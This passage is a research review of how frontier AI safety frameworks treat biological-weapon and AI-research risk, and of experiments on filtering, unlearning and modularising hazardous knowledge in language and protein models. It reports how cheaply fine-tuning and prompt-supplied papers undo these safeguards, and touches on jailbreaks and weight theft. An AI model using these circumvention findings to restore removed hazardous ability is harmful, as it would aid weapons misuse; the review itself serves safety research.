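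OpenAI can make any of these claims about a model that still has the dangerous knowledge. Filtering and unlearning could support the claim that users cannot get the harmful ability out, but OpenAI could also try to support it with refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. The tests OpenAI lists for that claim focus on what people can get from a model it runs. OpenAI doesn't specifically mention testing whether fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing material restores the ability, which someone with a stolen copy might try. It does mention fine-tuning in describing how it measures capability, so its testers could include this.

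For models that people might misuse, Google suggests safety post-training (further training in safe behaviour after pretraining), monitoring, action against abusive accounts, user verification, bug bounties, and finding and fixing jailbreaks. Its list for AI research also includes measures against large-scale misuse. Neither list includes data filtering or unlearning, though Google offers both lists only as examples.

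Before releasing a model at its critical level, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgement with a safety case. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. If so, Google's release would add less risk, and Google might accept safeguards it would otherwise consider too weak.

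Google's reviews cover internal use at the AI research levels but not at the biological and chemical levels. Google believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model to make a weapon. OpenAI also ties its biological misuse safeguards to external release.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and the upper two closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels for biology. The section on safety mitigations covers these risks together with cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control,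 and commits OpenAI to reducing each to an acceptable level. It does not assign particular measures to biology.

### Security for models with biological knowledge

Google recommends security level (SL) 2+ for its critical chemical and biological level, compared with SL3 and SL4 for AI research. Beyond RAND's SL2, SL2+ might include a team dedicated to insider threats, background checks, isolated environments for handling untrusted material, exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers, and staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour. Google would also check its training data for signs of tampering, not for dangerous knowledge.

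Google recognises that stolen or leaked weights could do great damage, because defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build. It still recommends only level 2+, since the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and probably couldn't carry out a theft that requires the skill of a cybercrime syndicate. This argument is reasonable for thieves who want a weapon for themselves, but it is weaker if a more capable group steals the weights and publishes or sells them, because people who could never have stolen the model would then have it. Removing the knowledge from the model would offer some protection in that case, as long as the new owners couldn't restore it.

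Anthropic made a related argument when it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025. The biological danger that concerned it was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to lead to this than theft was. Few employees could steal the model, and Anthropic did not think they significantly affected the risk.

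For new biological and chemical weapons, however, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, the same level as at its AI research threshold. A well-resourced team that could use a model to design a new weapon might also have the means to steal the model. The difference between biology and AI research is therefore less consistent than it appears from Google's framework alone. Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at this threshold.

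OpenAI applies the same security standard to High models in biology and in AI self-improvement, but in biology it also requires misuse safeguards before external release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 revision, gives the same interpretation of these requirements. At the Critical level, a halt on development applies in every tracked category, and for biology OpenAI also promises to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness.

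### OpenAI's change of approach to capability

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 change log that lowering risk "generally" doesn't mean lowering capability, and the statement makes no exception for biology. It favours leaving both biological knowledge and autonomy in place, so it cannot explain why anyone would remove only the biological knowledge. The word "generally" does allow exceptions, so the statement is consistent with the option of filtering or unlearning in the same document.

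The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scored models both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model scored medium if it could help existing experts make a known threat. It scored high if it could enable an expert to develop a new threat, or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, to make a threat.

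OpenAI had several ways of meeting the rule, and not all of them made the model less capable. Its examples included refusals, "redacting training data", greater compartmentalization and release to trusted users only. OpenAI regarded this last option as a potentially effective way to return to medium, although it would not change the model's answers on a test. Repeating the tests was therefore a poor way to judge some of the safeguards OpenAI would accept.

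The 2023 rule also applied to autonomy. OpenAI rated a model high if it could do open-ended, original machine learning work on a real production codebase and so take a significant step towards improving itself. A medium model might acquire resources by completing a series of tasks, or write well-specified code for a small practice project. Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to make a high model perform like a medium one on its autonomy tests before release. No current framework comes as close to requiring reduced autonomy, although OpenAI could still have relied on refusals rather than removing the capability.

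Since 2025, OpenAI has set out to assess how well each safeguard works instead of expecting the model's capability score to fall. It can release a model with a High biological score if it judges that refusals, monitoring and user checks reduce the risk enough. This approach suits controls much better, because a monitor might catch a dangerous request without changing the model's test score. OpenAI also has to know whether the monitor works, since anyone who got past it could still use the model's knowledge.

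### Where developers filter biological data

Developers of specialised biological models have gone further than the frameworks require. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than mainly from ordinary text, and scientists use them for tasks such as predicting a mutation's effects. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe data filtering as the "safeguard of choice" for these models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, and give two prominent examples.

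Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The filter targeted viruses that could threaten people, livestock or crops, and did not cover viruses that infect only bacteria. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. In both cases the developers could identify much of what they wanted to exclude by the organism it came from, without judging whether each sequence was useful for making a weapon.

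These developers had a practical reason to filter. Maiwald and colleagues explain that developers usually publish the weights of specialised biological models, which are smaller than frontier systems and easier to train, share and modify. Unlike a classifier, a filter still affects the model after someone downloads it, but the effect may not last. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

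Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering out information relevant to dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) is also widespread among language models in practical use. Their examples include a 2025 report from the Google DeepMind team responsible for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. They mention this only briefly in a review of earlier work and don't specify how much of the filtering concerned biology or chemistry. If they are right about Gemma, Google takes measures when training some models that its framework doesn't list. That would be consistent with Google's approach, since the company applies some safeguards during training and allows for stricter measures than the framework specifies.

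OpenAI's framework treats publishing a model's weights as a significant change that may call for a new assessment of the model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI could not rely on monitoring or identity checks after release, so it would have to argue mainly that people cannot elicit the harmful ability from the model. Filtering or unlearning would become much more useful in supporting that argument.

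The same argument would apply to a published model that could automate AI research. Evo 2 and ESM3-open are both biological models that anyone can download, so we cannot tell from them whether the subject or the open release did more to make filtering attractive. The table below compares the measures for biological and chemical weapons with those for AI research.

| Measure | Biological and chemical thresholds | AI research thresholds |
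| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, classifiers and protection against jailbreaks | Anthropic commits to classifiers; OpenAI and Google list refusal or safety training among their examples | Anthropic recommends safeguards that withstand state-backed teams; Google includes measures against large-scale misuse; OpenAI lists none specific to its High level |
| User checks and limits on access | Anthropic exempts trusted users from classifiers; OpenAI and Google suggest verifying users | Anthropic recommends restricting staff and models; Google suggests limiting what models can reach |
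| Safeguards for internal use | Google relies on background checks and access restrictions; OpenAI requires misuse safeguards only for external release | Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical AI development; Google reviews high-risk internal use |
| Security for the weights | Google recommends level 2+; Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for new weapons; OpenAI applies its High standard | Google recommends SL3 or SL4; Anthropic recommends roughly SL4; OpenAI applies the same High standard |
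| Halt to development | OpenAI halts at Critical until it has specified adequate controls | OpenAI applies the same rule |
| Data filtering or unlearning | OpenAI lists both as options; the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open filtered viral data | OpenAI's options also apply here, but it describes them as ways to erase specific knowledge |

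## How well biological knowledge can be removed from a model

The dangerous facts in biology are often specialised, such as how to alter a virus in the laboratory or which changes make it more infectious. A model can't easily infer them from general text because they come from experiments. Scientists report them in papers with a distinctive vocabulary, so a developer can find most of those papers.

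*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filtering works better on scientific knowledge than on bad behaviour because a model learns a scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, whereas it can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without any precise knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. The paper presents its explanation as speculation, but it fits the results for both knowledge and behaviour.

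### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, one on all the training data and the others on versions without biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team chose what to remove using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, and 24,453 scientific papers that the test's makers had collected on the same subjects.

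The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "virological surveillance". The team had a language model pick candidate terms from the hazardous papers and then check that each was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a mixture of hazardous and ordinary biology papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. This step takes very little compute because it only matches words, and it cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training set.

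In tests, the blocklist caught about 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter therefore passes flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimates the probability that a document contains hazardous knowledge, and the filter removes the document if that probability is above a set threshold.

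The filtering pipeline can process more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model (2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²²). About half of the filter's computation went to generating extra training examples for the classifier.

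Training had a main stage of 500 billion tokens and a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructive and specialised text. For one model, the team filtered using only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The table gives the models' scores. Random guessing would score about 25% on either biological test.

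| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, then blocklist and classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

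In the "options hidden" test, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options. Filtering lowered scores on this test to about chance. The filtered models did better on ordinary multiple choice, perhaps because comparing the options let them pick up clues from the wording. Someone who knew no biology and always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

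Filtering barely reduced general ability. The blocklist alone lowered scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the loss to 0.1 points. The blocklist probably also removed a good deal of harmless biology, since many of the documents it flagged were not hazardous, and broad tests like MMLU might not detect that loss.

Anthropic measured a smaller effect in a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained what they call a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP questions was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the model's lead over random guessing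 fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed about 42% of the lead in multiple choice and all of it when the options were hidden, although the two teams used different sets of questions. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Even their unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would remove from a model that would otherwise have a lot.

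Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still be a poor filter. They compared several classifiers on documents written by language models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many hazardous documents a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct. Running it on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The combination slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge, whereas the smaller classifier alone reduced it. Chen and colleagues think the real training documents may have differed too much from the model-written test documents.

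### Filtering individual tokens

A long article on a harmless subject may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to reveal much about dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology.

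They labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, to cover whole phrases like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full training set.

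Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model doesn't get it as context either. Removal worked better. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth.

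The factor of 7,000 makes the difference in knowledge sound larger than it is. Models improve slowly as developers add computing power, so a moderate drop in performance can correspond to an enormous difference in computing power. The exam results are easier to interpret. After token filtering, the largest model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change.

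When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text, but this also weakened the abilities they wanted the model to keep.

### Unlearning after pretraining

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model would have to train it again from scratch to benefit from filtering. Unlearning is much cheaper because it changes the existing model. One of the simplest methods, gradient ascent, was already in use on language models by 2023. In ordinary pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the model's average loss on a text of T tokens:

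L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The loss, L, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Gradient ascent minimizes −L on hazardous text, which raises L and makes the model worse at predicting that text. Suppose the model gives the correct next token in a laboratory procedure a probability of 0.5, so its loss on that token is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If gradient ascent lowers the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6. Nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model's knowledge, and researchers have often found that the method damages general ability.

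Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), published in 2024, became a standard method for comparison. It works on the model's internal activity while reading a text, which takes the form of long lists of numbers called vectors. In simplified form, its loss has two parts:

loss = distance from a random vector on hazardous text + α × change from the original model on harmless text

Reducing the first part scrambles how the model processes hazardous text. The second part keeps its processing of harmless text close to the original, and α sets the second part's weight.

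Later experiments showed that fine-tuning can quickly undo this sort of unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used another method, negative preference optimization, to reduce a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%, about the level of guessing. Three rounds of fine-tuning on the hazardous material brought it back to 51%. In a separate test of how many examples an attacker needs, 60 examples raised accuracy to 63%, but only to 36% when the researchers added their own protective method.

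*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that answered 51% of a set of WMDP-Bio questions correctly before unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on 1,020 questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had searched for a suitable learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Training on 1,020 questions shouldn't teach a model the answers to 255 different ones unless the two sets overlap a great deal, so the fine-tuning more likely restored access to knowledge the models still had than taught it anew.

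### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

Filtering holds up better under further training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Their knowledge of hazardous biology also stayed low when the team fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, as a user might for innocent reasons. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

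This is still little protection in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the 305-million-token attack would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might need scarcer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much of that effort an attacker could skip by using poorer material.

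In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining, again using medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

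| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, undoing the combination took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. Even so, that fine-tuning used 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens in the model's pretraining. The combination barely reduced performance on general text and moderately reduced performance on biology questions.

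Document filtering seems far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where it withstood hundreds of millions of tokens of further training, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training the filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can get much better at this by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer factual questions, an ability that probably takes longer to relearn. The experiments also differed in model size and subject. Factual questions are the more relevant measure of whether a filter would hinder someone seeking hazardous information.

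### Filtering viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The widest filter, which also covered close relatives of viral proteins, removed 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest covered only viruses that infect humans and removed 0.11%. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but it increased the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much.

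In one test, Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Removing all viral proteins from the largest model's training data lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 on viral proteins and left it unchanged on others. The fall varied widely between viruses. It was 0.342 for the family that includes HIV, the only family for which they could be confident of any fall at all, and 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about a particular pathogen would therefore have to test for that pathogen, because removal could fail for it even when the average result is good.

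Fine-tuning a model on the missing viral proteins to restore its lost performance could make it slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also recovered some of the ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. Proteins from different organisms follow many of the same physical rules, so a model can apply some of what it learns about one organism's proteins to another's.

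### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer could also direct hazardous knowledge to one part of a model during training, then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and directed the changes caused by 20 virology-related tokens to a small set of positions in its first eight layers. It then deleted those positions and retrained the model on virology. After retraining, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology, but only 0.032 higher on general text. The effect on hazardous biology extended beyond the 20 chosen tokens.

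This approach may cope better with imperfect labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refined the method and found that unlabeled hazardous examples still mostly changed the part of the model set aside for them. Deleting that part could therefore remove knowledge from documents that a filter would have missed. The refined method also removed more biology knowledge than the comparison methods did for the same loss of other knowledge.

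*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. The developer can switch on any combination, so a trusted laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. Removing a module was more resistant to malicious fine-tuning than unlearning was. The developer would still have to guard the complete model, as it would a separate unfiltered version.

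### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information given to it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this by making the models worse at using biological information in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts.

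O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool may gain little from having a model read it. This point is most convincing when a single paper contains the answer, as in their test. A more capable model might combine many papers and explain how to apply them, which could help a novice far more than the papers alone. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit this by controlling what the model searches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. Nobody can enforce such a limit on an open-weight model.

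Answering test questions is also very different from making a weapon. WMDP-Bio covers facts that are harmless in themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a real attack may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. The medical and protein experiments have even less to do with weapons. They show that a developer can make a model much worse at a chosen subject, but nobody has shown how much a given drop in these scores would reduce the chance of a successful attack.

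### Whether removal works better in larger models

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size in every study that has looked for a trend. Rathi and Radford found this in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found it from 8 million to 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues also report that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* shows the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models learn more from their training data, so they lose more when the hazardous part is removed. Between the smallest and largest protein models, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

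The evidence on relearning is more mixed. In the protein models, full recovery took about 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. Recovery also took a larger share of the pretraining tokens as models grew, although Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining, as developers normally do, and found that recovery took a smaller share of the computing power used in pretraining as models grew.

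Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering are similar. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Between their smallest and largest models, the computing power needed to undo the filter rose about 7-fold, while that needed for pretraining rose about 83-fold. An attacker would need more computing power to undo the filter on a larger model, but it would be a smaller fraction of what training that model from scratch requires.

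All these models are far smaller than frontier models. The largest model of published size in the filtering experiments, from O'Brien and colleagues, has 6.9 billion parameters. They tested only that size, so their results can't show a trend across model sizes. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a handful in its prompt.

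Developers with much larger models could help to settle this. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements from several frontier developers in 2025 and found that none of the developers said precisely what it had removed or how well the filter had worked.

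The experiments suggest six conditions under which a developer could remove another capability:

1. The capability depends on specific facts that the model can't readily work out from the rest of its training data.
2. Most of those facts appear in a small and recognisable part of the data. For hazardous biology, even the blocklist alone removed less than 10% of documents.
3. The developer knows what to remove before pretraining starts and can label it cheaply and accurately, since unlearning it afterwards is easy to reverse.
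4. The model can do without the material and still keep the abilities that the developer wants, including those in neighbouring subjects.
5. The developer can safely test whether the capability has gone, both before and after someone tries to restore it by fine-tuning.
6. Users and attackers can't easily supply the missing material themselves. Biology meets this condition only in part, because many of the relevant papers are public and a filtered model can use them as soon as they are in its prompt.

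## Whether autonomy and AI research skill can be removed

A developer that wants to remove hazardous biology can start from a few subjects and the papers written about them. AI research offers no such starting point. The work consists largely of writing code, planning experiments and reasoning about the results, and most people who ask a model to do these things have nothing to do with AI research. The case against removal rests on this overlap and has three premises:

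1. Autonomy and AI research draw on general skills in coding, planning and reasoning.
2. A model learns these skills from text spread throughout its training data, and from reinforcement learning.
3. Removing them would make the model much less useful for ordinary work.

If all three hold, the developer can't remove anything that would end the dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model intact. The argument is stronger for autonomy than for AI research, which also depends on specialist knowledge that a filter might find.

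### Knowledge and capability

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) distinguishes knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge, such as a particular fact, typically has a definite location in a model. A capability is spread more widely across the weights because it emerges when the model combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. For example, a model that has unlearned a particular software exploit might still reconstruct it from basic programming concepts, unless the developer removed those concepts too.

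Knowledge and abilities are harder to remove from a model when they are harder to trace to specific training data. According to Barez and colleagues, removing the effect of specific training examples is relatively simple. General knowledge is harder to remove because many documents may convey it, and because some knowledge is dangerous only in certain contexts. The hardest to remove are abilities that arise from a combination of basic skills, as when language understanding and reasoning together let a model solve complex problems. Such abilities can't be traced to any identifiable set of examples. The ability to carry out a long task without supervision seems to be of this kind.

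This argument is conceptual, but there is some evidence that skills overlap inside models. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) gave a small model, Gemma-2b-it, grade-school mathematics problems and short Python problems. They recorded which tokens activated individual neurons (units within the network) and had GPT-4 categorize those tokens. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets also responded to numbers, so deleting them to weaken coding could also weaken arithmetic. Two neurons are too few to show how common this overlap is, but Li and colleagues also report that an earlier method, which deletes the neurons that matter most for a skill, can harm a model's overall abilities.

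### Where a model learns to reason

Hazardous biology is a good target for filtering partly because each fact appears in few documents. To see whether reasoning is different, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind particular answers. The most direct method would be to delete a document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. That is far too expensive for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

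influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's weights and f measures how probable the model finds the answer, so ∇f(θ) describes how that probability changes with each weight. ∇L(x, θ) does the same for the model's loss on document x. H is a matrix describing how the total training loss curves around the current weights, and it converts ∇L(x, θ) into an estimate of how far the document would move the weights. A document gets a high score if training on it moved the weights in a direction that made the answer more likely.

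Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents by how much they influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, it almost never did. The influential documents instead tended to show how to solve that type of problem, through a formula or code, and the same documents often influenced many such questions. Code was heavily over-represented among them.

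Each document also mattered less for reasoning than for facts, which makes reasoning harder to filter out. Removing the one paper that supplies a fact may remove the fact, but if thousands of documents each contribute a little to a method, a model may still learn it from those the filter misses. The study used easy mathematical problems and found that methods carried over between questions of the same type but not between different types. AI research is much more varied, so a model probably draws on an even wider range of documents to do it, though nobody has measured this.

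Models can also learn a skill from fragments in documents about other subjects, which makes the skill harder to filter out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from short French passages in a few of its English training documents. Code also appears in fragments, in forum answers, tutorials and scientific papers. A filter that works on individual tokens could remove many of these fragments. Planning is much harder to label because it has no vocabulary of its own. A repair manual, a military history and a recipe all show how to break a goal down into steps.

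Rathi and Radford use a classifier to find text that contains knowledge of a subject, as a proxy for text that improves an ability. They point out that some text improves an ability without containing any of the relevant knowledge. The proxy worked well for medicine, but it would probably work much worse for reasoning, which a document about almost anything could improve.

The evidence about reinforcement learning is thinner. Rathi and Radford argue, citing earlier studies, that pretraining gives a model its abilities indiscriminately and that later training mostly brings them out in a usable form. If so, a developer that filtered the pretraining data well enough wouldn't have to worry much about what reinforcement learning added.

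Alternatively, reinforcement learning itself may teach models to complete long tasks. Filtering text would then do little to prevent autonomy, since a model would learn it from its own attempts. But the developer chooses the training tasks, so it would have a much clearer target and could leave out long unsupervised tasks and AI research tasks without sorting any text. The premise about reinforcement learning therefore doesn't clearly support the conclusion that there is nothing separable to remove. Someone who obtained the weights could add the missing training, but would need suitable tasks, a way to score them and the computing power to run them.

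### What a model loses without code

Code is the most obvious material to leave out of the training data, because almost all AI research requires it and a developer can easily recognise most of it. Whether this would ruin the model for other purposes depends on how much its other abilities rely on code.

Several studies suggest that training on code improves general reasoning to some extent. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared models trained on ordinary language with a model of 2.6 billion parameters trained on a mixture that included code. The model trained with code did better on most reasoning tasks, even though most of the tasks had nothing to do with programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that found similar improvements across tasks, subjects and model sizes.

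Such comparisons are hard to interpret because removing code from a dataset also makes the dataset smaller. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) raises this problem about an earlier experiment in which removing code harmed question answering in several subjects, since some of the harm may have come from training on less data. The paper therefore distinguishes between adding code to a fixed amount of ordinary text and replacing some of that text with code. A developer that removed code would similarly have to choose whether to replace it, and could limit the damage by adding other material.

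*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives an idea of the size of the effect in mathematics. The researchers gave a model further training on code, mathematical text or both, then tested it on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). They repeated the tests with the model allowed to write and use Python programs.

| Further training | Grade-school problems | Competition problems | Grade-school problems, using Python |
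| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 400 billion tokens of code | 5.9% | 3.6% | 12.4% |
| 150 billion tokens of mathematics | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| The code, then the mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| The code and mathematics mixed together | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% |

When the model could not use Python, most of the improvement came from the mathematical text. Training on code first added only 1.4 points on grade-school problems and 2.2 points on competition problems, and mixing code in with the mathematics lowered both scores. Code helped much more when the model could use Python. On these figures, a model that had never been trained on code would lose a little mathematical skill and much of its ability to use software tools, which is closer to the skills used in AI research.

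*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports an experiment with models of under a billion parameters. The researchers left out one training dataset at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out StarCoder, a collection of code, worsened performance on both code and mathematics but had a limited effect on general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of educational web pages, worsened performance most broadly.

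The claim that removal would damage ordinary usefulness is therefore too broad. A model trained without code would probably still answer factual questions and summarise documents well. It would be little use as a programming assistant and would probably reason somewhat less well, although experiments on such small models can't show how large the loss would be at the frontier. It might still be able to plan and to persuade people to do things for it, so leaving out code could do more to prevent AI research than autonomy.

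### Attempts to remove coding skill

The best result so far for removing coding ability comes from *Reveal and Release* (2025). The researchers had a model answer a set of Python exercises and then trained it to unlearn those answers. At the same time, they trained it on grade-school mathematics, which they chose because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. Afterwards, the model solved none of the exercises in a more thorough version of the Python test but kept its mathematical ability.

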